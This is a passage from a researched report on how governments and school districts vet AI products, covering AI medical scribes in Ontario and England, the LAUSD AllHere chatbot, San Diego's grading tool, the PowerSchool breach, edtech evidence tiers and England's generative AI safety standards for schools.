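| Spence's recommendation | Auditor General of Ontario's record of the reply |
|---|---|
| Obtain outside security reports every year | Supply Ontario has put this in all current scribe contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing | It will do so in future AI purchases |
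| Require live demonstrations | It will "consider" them |
| Make doctors confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | It will ask vendors whether this is feasible in future purchases |

The government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The audit includes detailed replies from the ministry responsible for procurement, but they are about other AI systems, such as the chatbot that civil servants use.

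Most of these promises will not affect the scribes already on sale. Supply Ontario's list has grown to 29 vendors, and the arrangement runs until April 2028. The Auditor General's office normally follows up after two years, which would be about two weeks after the arrangement expires.

### England's self-certified registry

Spence said England had stricter rules, because NHS England had told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. England has since changed that requirement.

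The NHS registry of scribe suppliers opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 companies and had 30 by 8 October, the latter figure according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. NHS England urged NHS organisations to use the registry and suggested that scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, more cautiously called the registry a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of the technology (Digital Health, *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*).

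To join, a supplier fills in a set of documents listed in NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), a notice of February 2026. They include:

- a completed DTAC form with its certificates
- proof of Class I registration, and of how the supplier monitors safety after sale
- a document on performance, including the accuracy, limits and bias of the AI model
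- case studies or reports showing a benefit in the NHS
- recorded demonstrations of each capability, up to three minutes long
- prices, and details of how the scribe connects to patient records
- a signed declaration about what the product can do and how well it performs

The NHS hub that runs the registry aims to review applications within two weeks. It checks for errors and missing documents and gives feedback on the videos. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* calls this work "preliminary completion checks" and states that NHS England does not endorse any of the suppliers. Each NHS body still has to run its own purchase, because the registry is not a framework agreement.

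The registry saves work because a hospital can ask the hub for suppliers' files instead of requesting the same documents from 30 companies. But for its three-minute video, a supplier will naturally choose a consultation that its scribe handles well. Ontario's test had faults, but it gave every vendor the same two conversations. NHS England also tells local bodies to adopt scribes "at pace", which gives hospitals less time for the checks that the registry leaves to them.

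### When a scribe is not a medical device

On 29 July 2026 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which explains when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. This depends on the scribe's intended purpose, as the manufacturer describes it in instructions, labels and advertising. A scribe intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, for a clinician to review, is not a medical device. Nor is one that drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record.

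Two of the guidance's nine examples describe scribes with exactly the same function, summarising consultations. Only one of them is a device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe is also a device if it orders tests without asking a doctor, or if it suggests diagnoses, even if an on-screen warning tells doctors not to rely on them.

Mistakes alone do not change a product's regulatory status. If a scribe meant only for summaries invents a diagnosis, the MHRA does not treat it as a diagnostic product, even though the error could harm the patient. The MHRA does expect the manufacturer to design against such errors.

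Doctors' groups objected. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a scribe already makes judgements when it selects what is important enough to include in a summary. The college fears that manufacturers will be able to avoid regulation by how they market similar products, and that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on doctors and hospitals. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* add that doctors are not trained to assess these products. Suppliers were happier, and techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the clarity.

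The decision removed less independent testing than the objections might suggest, since manufacturers of Class I products usually declare their own compliance. The bigger loss is in monitoring after the sale, because the manufacturer of a medical device must by law monitor its safety and report serious incidents to the MHRA. If a scribe is not a device, those duties don't apply, and a hospital that wants them has to put them in the contract.

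It is also less clear what a place on the registry means. The February notice required Class I registration from every supplier, but version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July, calls for registration only "as applicable". *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, still advised suppliers that they would generally need to register to be listed. A hospital should therefore ask each supplier whether its current product is registered, and for what purpose.

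### What local buyers in England now have to do

The head of the MHRA and NHS England's chief digital officer wrote to hospital leaders on the day the guidance came out. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), confirms that "some" products that only transcribe and summarise are outside the device rules, and that NHS organisations remain responsible for using them safely. The clinical safety standards described earlier still apply to every scribe, whether or not it counts as a medical device.

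Hospital boards must check that staff review each note before anyone relies on it, that incident reporting works, and that contracts give them rights over performance and changes to the product. They also have to notice when a product's regulatory status changes. A supplier might sell a scribe that only writes summaries, then add suggested diagnoses six months later. The new feature could make the scribe a medical device while the hospital still relies on its old safety assessment.

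Under NHS England's guidance, hospitals should also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They should confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents, and be aware that it may work less well for people who speak English as a second language or have a speech impairment. A pilot can last up to four months, and the supplier must still meet all the requirements during it.

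If a scribe's error harms a patient, the hospital may have to pay, because it cannot transfer its duty of care to a supplier. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which will be easier if the contract specifies who is liable for what. NHS England describes this area of law as largely uncharted.

Nobody yet knows how often these errors reach patients. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has begun investigating scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that adoption is accelerating before people fully understand the risks, and that systems for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal them. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

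### How accurate are the notes?

*One note in three* (2026), the largest of the recent audits, found serious problems in about a third of notes. Researchers tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, a mix of recorded British and American appointments and scripted ones, which produced 565 notes. Repeated searches found 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded the unimportant ones and asked two AI models to refute as many of the remaining 5,898 as they could. The models failed to refute 618, and 31.3% of notes contained at least one of these.

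Many of the errors concerned drugs and allergies. Some notes contained invented details about the patient's identity. For telephone consultations, two of the three scribes recorded patients' descriptions of their symptoms as findings from a physical examination, although the doctor could not have examined them. If the 31.3% rate held in ordinary practice, a family doctor with 30 appointments a day would have to find important errors in about nine notes a day.

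That figure may still be too low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by the same team, found that AI judges could check what was in a note but did little better than chance at spotting omissions. Omissions made up 54 to 86% of errors in three audits by people, against 23% in this one. Differences in how the audits counted errors could explain that gap. The one earlier study that counted affected notes in the same way got a similar result, with omissions in 18% of notes compared with 15% in this one.

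A buyer that writes its own test consultations can guard against this. It knows what the patient said, so it can list the facts that belong in the note and have someone check that each one is there.

How AI scribes compare with human doctors depends on how researchers test them. A study led by the US Veterans Health Administration used recordings of five simulated appointments, some with accented speech, background noise or people wearing masks. For each appointment, 11 scribes and three clinicians each wrote a note, and six raters scored the notes without knowing their source (NEJM Clinician). The scribes' notes scored up to 23 points lower than the clinicians' on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). They were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality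 medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026).

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small trial in an outpatient clinic, found the opposite. Across 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, the scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy. A likely explanation is that clinicians write fuller notes for a study than they do between patients, so a scribe looks better when compared with an ordinary note. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the matter, but a wrong dose in a well-organised note is particularly dangerous because the doctor sees a tidy note and has no reason to check it again.

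Choosing a different product would not remove the need to check a scribe's notes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for family doctors and found that none was consistently free of errors and all six left things out.

### How much time do scribes save?

NHS England relies on a study it sponsored, in which scribes shortened appointments by 8.2% and increased the time clinicians spent dealing directly with patients by 23.5%. In a ten-minute appointment, 8.2% is about 50 seconds. Doctors may save more time afterwards on finishing their notes, but the two or three minutes in the January announcement look like a best case.

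Randomised trials have found smaller savings. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a trial in which doctors spent about 9.5% less time on notes, but the scribes made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. Another review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty. Its combined estimate favours scribes but is compatible with no saving or some extra work.

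Spending less time on documentation does not always shorten appointments. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in simulated appointments, a scribe cut the share of time spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% but did not significantly shorten the appointments overall. A hospital that buys scribes to see more patients should therefore measure appointment length rather than typing time.

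There is better evidence that scribes make doctors' work less tiring. In a randomised trial of 238 American doctors, those who used either of two scribes reported a lower workload than those who worked as usual. A larger before-and-after study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that the proportion of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. It had no comparison group, so some of that fall may have come from the novelty of the tool or from who chose to take part. Still, patients benefit when doctors are less exhausted, which is a reason for health services to keep buying scribes while they improve the checks.

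### What each buyer tested, trusted and left to doctors

| | Ontario | England |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the central buyer | Two simulated consultations | None, apart from viewing suppliers' videos |
| Condition for joining the list | 371 points out of 530 | A complete set of documents |
| Taken largely on the supplier's word | Security, location of data, bias controls, and that the notes were unedited | Capability and performance |
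| Left to clinics and hospitals | Choosing a scribe and checking its notes | Safety assessment, contract, monitoring and checking notes |

Ontario's mistake is more frustrating because its evaluators found the errors, but the scoring system gave them almost no weight. England has been more open about what its list does not guarantee. This helps a large hospital with its own safety specialists, but a small practice may have nobody who can judge the documents and may treat the list as an endorsement anyway.

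Both buyers depend on the doctor to catch mistakes. Doctors can easily spot some, such as a record of a physical examination during a phone call, but others are harder to notice. A doctor who has seen 20 patients since the morning may not remember that one of them briefly mentioned feeling hopeless, and if the scribe left it out, nothing in the note will remind the doctor. Using a scribe may also weaken the doctor's memory of the appointment. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit.

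Spence's proposal that doctors confirm their review in the software would at least stop unread notes from entering the record by default, but it would not show how carefully doctors had read them. Clinics could learn more by rating a sample of notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them for omissions, invented content and other errors. They also scored how much harm each error could have done if nobody had corrected it.

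Ratings like these still depend partly on what the doctor remembers. A second clinician could check the note against the recording, but only if the recording still exists. Supply Ontario expects vendors to destroy their copy of the note and related personal information once the doctor has moved the note into the patient's record. That protects patients' privacy but may destroy the best evidence of the scribe's errors. A clinic that wants to audit its scribe would need to arrange for a small sample of recordings to be kept for a few weeks, and tell patients why.

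## Why has the vetting of school technology failed?

Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them, though it gave the results little weight. American school districts often buy software without testing it. In the best-known failure, Los Angeles hired a small company to build a chatbot and lost the chatbot within three months of its launch. In San Diego, the school board approved an AI grading tool, apparently without realizing it had done so. Thousands of other districts kept their pupils' records with PowerSchool, a large, established supplier that had left a login poorly protected.

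### How Los Angeles bought "Ed"

After the pandemic, the Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD), the second largest in the United States, had high absence rates and falling results. It responded with Ed, an online platform meant to bring together each pupil's grades, assignments and support services, with a chatbot. The chatbot came from AllHere, a Boston company founded in 2016 by Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former maths teacher. AllHere had started by messaging families about attendance and had little or no experience with AI, according to Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*.

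In June 2023 the school board approved a five-year contract worth up to $6.2 million. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, has said that AllHere won the contract through the competitive bidding required by law and that he had no role in the choice. Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation that raises questions about this account. In January 2023, Debra Kerr, a consultant for AllHere and a longtime friend of Carvalho's, invited senior district staff to a meeting with Smith-Griffin. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place.

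Buyers are supposed to consult the market, so meeting a vendor before a tender is not improper in itself. It becomes unfair if one company helps to shape the requirements or learns something its rivals don't. The bids and the district's evaluation of them might show whether either happened here, but the public has not seen them. The 74, the news site that Keierleber and Moore write for, requested them in September 2024. Seventeen months later, a district employee emailed to ask whether it still wanted them.

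Carvalho launched Ed on 20 March 2024 and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 pupils in 101 schools, but only a small number of schools tried it, each with a sample of pupils and parents. The chatbot answered only questions it recognised and might otherwise tell a pupil to ask a teacher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students*. On 14 June AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off, though the rest of the platform stayed online. Tony Aguilar, a senior district official, said nobody at the district had seen any sign of trouble before that day.

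LAUSD paid AllHere about $3 million in the first year of a five-year contract, nearly half the contract's maximum value. Officials said the payments matched the work done and that the district had achieved its goal of developing a product. Software costs most to build at the beginning, so paying early was not necessarily careless. But a district spokesperson refused to discuss the chatbot's performance or say how many people had used it, according to CalMatters' *California’s two biggest school districts botched AI deals*. Without that information, the public cannot judge what the $3 million bought.

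### What the whistleblower alleged

Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until April 2024, said the company had taken shortcuts with pupils' data. When a pupil typed even "Hello", he said, the chatbot retrieved everything the district's systems held about the pupil and their family. He also alleged that AllHere unnecessarily shared prompts containing personal information with other companies, and processed seven out of eight requests on overseas servers. Whiteley says he warned district officials and never got a reply.

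The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* reports that Carvalho knew of no breach that had exposed anyone's information. He said AllHere had denied the allegations to the district. He promised that a task force of independent experts would investigate the failure, and expected the investigation to take about three months. After 19 months, Keierleber and Moore could find no published results. The district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley, but the office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere.

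Tony Aguilar told the Los Angeles Times that the conduct Whiteley described would violate the contract. If Whiteley is right, the district had the protection it needed in its contract, but nobody checked whether AllHere was complying.

An engineer could have tested the chatbot with an invented pupil. The district would create a record with a false name, address and medical history, log in as that pupil, and type "Hello". The laptop's traffic would show only a message going to AllHere, so the engineer would also need AllHere's server logs to see which records the chatbot had retrieved and where it had sent them. A district therefore needs a contractual right to inspect those logs before the product goes live.

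### The fraud charges and the FBI search

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that in spring 2021 she told potential investors that AllHere's 2020 revenue was about $3.7 million, when it was actually about $11,000. She also allegedly listed New York City's schools as a customer when AllHere had no contract with them. According to *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, she obtained nearly $10 million from investors during the scheme.

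Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*. The court postponed conferences three times in 2025 to give the two sides more time, and the file showed no activity between late September 2025 and March 2026. The charges concern what she told investors and do not allege that she defrauded LAUSD.

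On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and Kerr's home in Florida. Authorities have not explained the investigation, according to PBS's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search*. But *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) reports that several people who reviewed the warrant confirmed it concerned AllHere. Kerr had worked to help AllHere win the Los Angeles contract, and claims the company owes her $630,000. Carvalho denies wrongdoing.

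The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the search and later prepared to dismiss him. In a letter of 8 June, its president accused him of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinner events while the district was choosing a supplier. His lawyers replied that outside organisations' payments for his travel were public and that he had often discussed them with the district's general counsel. They also said earlier district inquiries had cleared him of misconduct over AllHere. Dale reports both accounts in *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned*.

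Carvalho resigned on 21 June 2026, days before the board planned to vote. Prosecutors had not charged him or Kerr and had given no timetable (Blume, 2026, *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*). In early August the district released its own investigation report, which Carvalho's lawyers say found no evidence that he had violated federal law in his dealings with AllHere. LAUSD has since suspended pupils' use of AI and adopted new standards for suppliers.

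### Which checks might have worked

If the records support it, the district's defence that it ran a competitive tender would answer the suspicion of favouritism. It would not show that AllHere could do the work. Evaluators in a tender compare what bidders tell them, and the most ambitious promise may score highest if nobody tests it. LAUSD could have used several checks, each for a different problem:

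| Problem | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful finances and customers | Audited accounts, and calls to the customers the company names | Before the award |
| Little experience with AI | A live demonstration using questions from the district's own pupils | Before the award |
| A consultant with ties to the superintendent | A declaration of everyone the bidder is paying to win the contract, and of staff's links to them | With the bid |
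| Alleged misuse of pupils' data | The test with an invented pupil | Before the launch |
| A chatbot that few people used | A trial in a few schools, with later payments depending on the results | Before a wider launch |
| Sudden collapse | Regular financial reports, and a right to take over the software | During the contract |

Even a careful look at AllHere's accounts might not have exposed the alleged fraud. Its investors had more money at stake than LAUSD and allegedly believed false figures for years. Prosecutors say that investors and an outside accountant noticed a discrepancy by accident, and that Smith-Griffin then tried to hide the truth by setting up a fake email account for AllHere's financial consultant. It would have been harder for AllHere to mislead someone who called New York City's schools to ask whether they were customers, but it isn't known whether AllHere gave Los Angeles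 the same customer list that it allegedly gave investors.

The trial in a few schools is the most dependable of these checks because it does not rely on the vendor's honesty. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, recommends testing any tool with a small group of its eventual users before introducing it more widely (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*). Ed reached only a few schools at first, but the district had already announced it at a ceremony attended by California's governor. Officials who have announced a tool that publicly will find it hard to abandon it after a disappointing trial.

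### The grading tool that San Diego's board missed

San Diego Unified's problem came to light in June 2024, the month Ed closed. The previous summer, the district had acquired a tool that suggests grades for pupils' writing. Jen Roberts, a high-school teacher, told CalMatters that the tool saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave a pupil the wrong grade. Two school board members then told the local news site Voice of San Diego that they had not known of any contract involving AI.

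The tool was part of a broader contract with Houghton Mifflin, an educational publisher. The board had approved that contract unanimously and without discussion, together with more than 70 other items. A spokesperson said the district would try harder to tell board members about relevant contract details.

San Diego needed a way to notice that one part of a publishing contract could affect pupils' grades. The checks that might have protected Los Angeles would have done little there, because Houghton Mifflin did not collapse and nobody accused it of misusing data. A district could ask every bidder to list each AI function in its products and state whether teachers can switch it off. Staff could then ask the board to vote separately on any function that affects grades or placement. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, includes grading and predicting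 dropouts among the uses that should be labelled high-risk.

A list made at purchase soon goes out of date. Alix Gallagher, an education policy specialist at Stanford, told CalMatters that administrators will need to ask about software updates too, because companies are adding AI to products schools already have. The contract could require the vendor to leave new AI functions switched off until the district approves them. San Diego's board was probably not unusual. Michael Matsuda, superintendent of a district in Anaheim, had hosted a national AI summit that March, but he said he did not know whether his teachers used AI for grading.

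### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool lacked AllHere's obvious weaknesses. It was one of the largest companies in its field, and thousands of North American districts used its software to store pupils' names, addresses and grades. Some also stored medical notes and Social Security numbers. In December 2024 an attacker used a stolen password to enter the company's customer support portal, then used a maintenance tool there to get into schools' databases.

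The missing safeguard was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. It is cheap and common, and it normally stops an attacker who has only a stolen password. PowerSchool discovered the theft on 28 December and began telling schools on 7 January. US prosecutors later said that the attackers had threatened to release information about more than 60 million pupils and 10 million teachers. Toronto's school board said its stolen records went back to 1985.

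PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for an assurance that the attackers had deleted the data. In May 2025 extortionists used data from the same theft to demand more money from individual school districts. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to his part in the attack. That October a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. Texas sued PowerSchool, alleging that it had misled customers about its security.

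A district that asked whether PowerSchool supported multi-factor authentication might have received a truthful yes about teachers' logins. It would have been more useful to ask which of the vendor's own staff accounts could reach the district's data, and how the company protected each one.

Districts also controlled some protections themselves. In November 2025 the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta published investigations into how school boards there had managed PowerSchool. They found that many boards had left privacy and security terms out of their contracts and had not checked how the company protected the data. Boards had also allowed the company's support staff to connect remotely at any time, although they could have opened that access only when they needed help. Deleting the records of pupils who had left long ago would have reduced the harm even if every other defence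 had failed.

### What school apps do with pupils' data

Researchers had found widespread problems with how pupils' data was handled before either Ed or the PowerSchool breach. In 2022 Human Rights Watch examined more than 160 online learning products that 49 governments had endorsed for use during the pandemic. It concluded that almost nine in ten handled data in ways that put children's rights at risk or infringed them. Many could track children or send information about them to advertising companies. Some governments had built these products themselves, so official endorsement did not show that anyone had checked the software for trackers.

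Internet Safety Labs, an American non-profit that tests software, published a similar study in the same year. It examined more than 1,700 apps that 663 American schools used or recommended, and found that 96% shared children's information with third parties. That figure includes sharing for ordinary reasons, such as storing data with a cloud company. The more worrying finding was how often the recipients were in advertising or data analytics, since an app can teach fractions without sending children's information to advertisers.

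Both studies describe apps as they were in 2021 and 2022. Some companies have changed their products since, but regulators have continued to find serious cases. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Edmodo, an online classroom service, of using children's data for advertising and of leaving schools to obtain parents' consent without properly explaining what this required. In December 2025 the FTC took action against Illuminate Education over a breach that exposed the data of about 10 million pupils. The attacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier.

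Reading a privacy policy would not have revealed that a former employee's login still worked. Researchers found the trackers by running the apps and recording where the data went. Districts can seldom do this alone, but one laboratory can do it for every school that uses the same app.

### Evidence that a product helps pupils learn

A product that protects pupils' data may still not help them learn. UNESCO's 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* cites a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states, in which only 11% asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting education technology. The survey predates today's AI tools, and peer review is a demanding standard for a small purchase. But vendors have little reason to pay for a trial if nine in ten buyers don't ask for such evidence. According to the same report, only 7% of British edtech companies had run a randomised controlled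 trial.

American law does define what counts as evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools since 2015, has four tiers. An AI algebra tutor might qualify for them as follows:

| Tier | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-designed experiment | Researchers draw lots to decide which classes get the tutor, and those classes score higher |
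| 2. Moderate | At least one well-designed quasi-experiment | Schools that chose the tutor do better than similar schools that did not |
| 3. Promising | At least one well-designed correlational study that allows for selection bias | Pupils who use the tutor more score higher, after allowing for their earlier marks |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | A reason, based on good research, to expect a benefit, and continuing efforts to study the effects | Research shows that practice with feedback helps, and the tutor provides it |

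Studies in the top three tiers must find a statistically significant benefit. Under federal guidance, studies in the top two should also include at least 350 pupils and more than one site.

The fourth tier does not require a completed study of the product itself. Almost any tutoring product can meet its first requirement, a rationale based on research, because research supports practice, feedback and one-to-one help in general. The second requirement, ongoing study of the product's effects, could be valuable, but the law sets no deadline for a result. An American vendor can therefore stay in tier 4 indefinitely as long as the study continues, whereas a German manufacturer with a provisional listing has at most 24 months to finish its trial.

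The law also requires little or no evidence for many purchases. Districts must meet one of the first three tiers when they spend certain federal money on improving their weakest schools. For many other federal programmes, tier 4 is enough, and in some cases the requirement applies only where the state decides that evidence is reasonably available. A district that buys an AI tutor with local money does not have to meet any tier.

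Even tier 1 requires only one good study, which the vendor may pay for, so a vendor can run several trials and cite the one that shows a benefit. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a tutor that has no effect. By the usual standard of significance, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 22%. Under the federal guidance, a rigorous study that finds significant harm can cancel out a favourable one, but nine studies that find no effect do not. A district should therefore ask for every study the company has run.

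Tier 3 has a further weakness, because pupils who often choose to use a tutor may be more motivated than those who don't. Researchers can allow for earlier marks, but motivation is harder to measure. *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), by the education writer Laurence Holt, pointed out that studies of well-known maths programs reported gains among pupils who used them as recommended, but only about 5% of pupils with access did so. A district that buys 10,000 licences because of such a study might see the advertised gain in about 500 pupils.

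As with the German trials of digital therapies, a good result does not show that a tutor is safe, and it applies only to the version that researchers studied.

### Why districts keep making the same mistakes

Privacy paperwork often takes the place of testing. American districts have legal duties to protect pupils' records, so many have a standard privacy agreement, sometimes shared with other districts, and someone responsible for getting vendors to sign it. Far fewer have anyone responsible for checking whether the product does what the vendor promised. The agreement gives a district grounds to act after a breach, but it doesn't verify where a chatbot sends its prompts, and a tool can comply with every clause and still grade essays badly.

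A shortage of staff explains much of the failure. Instructure counted 3,001 tools in the average district. Spending just two hours on each would take about 6,000 hours, or more than three people working full-time for a year. Gallagher told CalMatters that it is "close to impossible" for districts to keep up, particularly small ones. A district could start by blocking tools that nobody needs, then reserve proper tests for products that talk to pupils unsupervised, influence grades or hold sensitive records. For the rest, a brief check of the data terms might have to do.

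Districts also pay too little attention to whether a vendor will survive. A district can ask how many months the company's cash would last at its current rate of loss, without counting sales it hopes to make. This is better than rejecting every company that loses money, which would exclude most start-ups, including some with good products. A vendor with $500,000 in cash that spends $250,000 more each month than it earns has two months left. The district could still buy from that vendor if it paid in stages and could manage without the product.

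Failures leave few records that another buyer can use. In October 2022, months before Los Angeles chose AllHere, Miami-Dade's school board awarded the company a $1.89 million contract for text messages to pupils. In November 2024 the district moved to bar AllHere from its schools for three years because the company had abandoned the contract. Such a ban protects only the district that imposes it, and AllHere was already bankrupt by then.

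Los Angeles could have learned from an earlier failure. In 2013 it announced a plan to give every pupil an iPad, but few classrooms adopted them, and the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts. The investigation ended without charges, according to Peetz Stephens and colleagues. When Ed failed in 2024, most of what the public learned came from reporters and a former employee.

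The GovAI Coalition's registry holds vendors' descriptions of their own products. A companion list of failures could record the product and version, what went wrong, whether the vendor fixed it, and whom to call. Districts have reasons to keep failures quiet, since publicity is embarrassing and a vendor might sue. A state education department would be better placed to keep the list, and could give each vendor a right of reply.

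## What do schools now require of AI suppliers?

Since the failures in Los Angeles and San Diego and the breach at PowerSchool, schools and governments have begun to ask more of AI suppliers. England has published detailed safety standards for generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content), but suppliers do not yet have to meet them. In the United States, a teachers' union has persuaded Microsoft and Anthropic to sign a binding contract on safety and pupils' data. The two largest American school districts have stopped most of their pupils from using generative AI at school.

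### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) describes the features an AI product should have for schools in England to consider it safe. The department wrote the guidance mainly for suppliers and expanded it in January 2026. Nine of its 13 headings cover fairly familiar matters. The department sets expectations but no tests, so the last column of the table suggests tests that a school, or someone acting for many schools, could try.

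| Heading | Main expectations | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Say which ages and subjects the product is for, and support any claims with evidence | Ask for the study behind each claim on the supplier's website |
| Educational use cases | Choose from a list that includes marking, tutoring and lesson planning | Check that the school's planned use is among those chosen |
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and with misspellings | Make the same forbidden request in the first message and the fortieth, in English and in Polish |
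| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and replies, and alert staff to harmful searches and signs that a child is at risk | Type a scripted disclosure and time the alert |
| Security | Resist users who try to get round the safeguards, and test each new version before release | Repeat known tricks after every model update |
| Privacy and data protection | Explain the use of data in language that suits the pupil's age, and assess the risks | Ask a 12-year-old to read the notice and say what happens to their chats |
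| Intellectual property | Get the owner's permission before training a model on pupils' or teachers' work | Read the supplier's contract with the company that provides its model |
| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users, including children | Ask how many of the testers had special educational needs |
| Governance | Assess risks and have a formal complaints procedure | Make a complaint and see how long the answer takes |

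Many AI products for schools run on a model that another company built. The Department for Education holds the school's direct supplier responsible for meeting the standards, so an edtech firm can't excuse a harmful reply by blaming the model's developer.

The four headings added in 2026 cover how a product could affect a child's thinking and feelings. Under cognitive development, an AI tutor should start with hints and "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". It should count how often pupils ask it to do the work for them and report the count to their teachers. Suppliers should also publish a plan for studying the product's effects on children's development.

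A buyer could test the rule on full solutions with 50 maths problems. The tester would use each problem in three separate conversations, first asking for the answer outright, then typing a random number as an "attempt", and finally claiming that a teacher had given permission. The buyer would count how many of the 150 conversations produced a full solution too early. It is hard to judge whether an attempt is "genuine", because a pupil who types "7" without any working may have thought hard or may have guessed. The buyer and supplier need to agree in advance how to treat such cases, or the supplier can dispute every failure.

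Under the section on emotional and social development, a product should not seem to be a person. It should avoid phrases such as "I think" and characters with human personalities, except in a short role play such as practising French in an imaginary café. It should limit how long pupils can use it, and only staff should be able to lift the limit. General chatbots would fail this section because they routinely say "I". Shortly after the update, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools schools were using or considering would not yet meet the new sections.

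Under the mental health section, products should detect signs of distress, including less obvious ones such as a surge in night-time use or repeated refusal to end a session. They should direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. High-risk alerts should arrive "within an agreed timescale", which the department leaves to the school and supplier.

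To test this, a school could write 40 conversations, 20 that show signs of distress and 20 that don't, such as one in which a pupil asks about suicide in *Hamlet*. It would count false alarms as well as missed cases, since a product that flagged every conversation would catch all 20 that show distress. False alarms matter for the same reason as with sepsis alerts. If 800 pupils each had one harmless conversation a day and the product wrongly flagged 2% of them, the safeguarding lead would receive 16 false alarms a day.

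The section on manipulation applies to products for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out flattery, false confidence, guilt as a motivator, and designs that push users towards paid features. A school can check for flattery by submitting a deliberately poor essay and seeing whether the product praises it.

These sections require a supplier to watch children closely. A product should report on every pupil's use and flag personal disclosures, yet store as little personal data as possible. The department tries to reconcile these aims by limiting who can see the information and banning its use for anything else. A school still has to decide how much monitoring it wants and tell pupils about it.

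### Who checks compliance in England

The standards are guidance, and no official body yet checks products against them. Parts of them repeat existing law, such as data protection law, which regulators can enforce. The rest, including the rule about hints before answers, binds a supplier only if a school puts it in the contract. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee in written evidence that certification and purchasing schemes for school technology rely heavily on vendors' documents, with little independent checking of how products behave.

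Suppliers may also disagree in good faith about what the standards mean. In autumn 2026 the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited the public to send in imaginary products that met the standards, failed them or raised hard questions. The department is working with the university to publish a selection. Such examples could help settle what counts as a genuine attempt.

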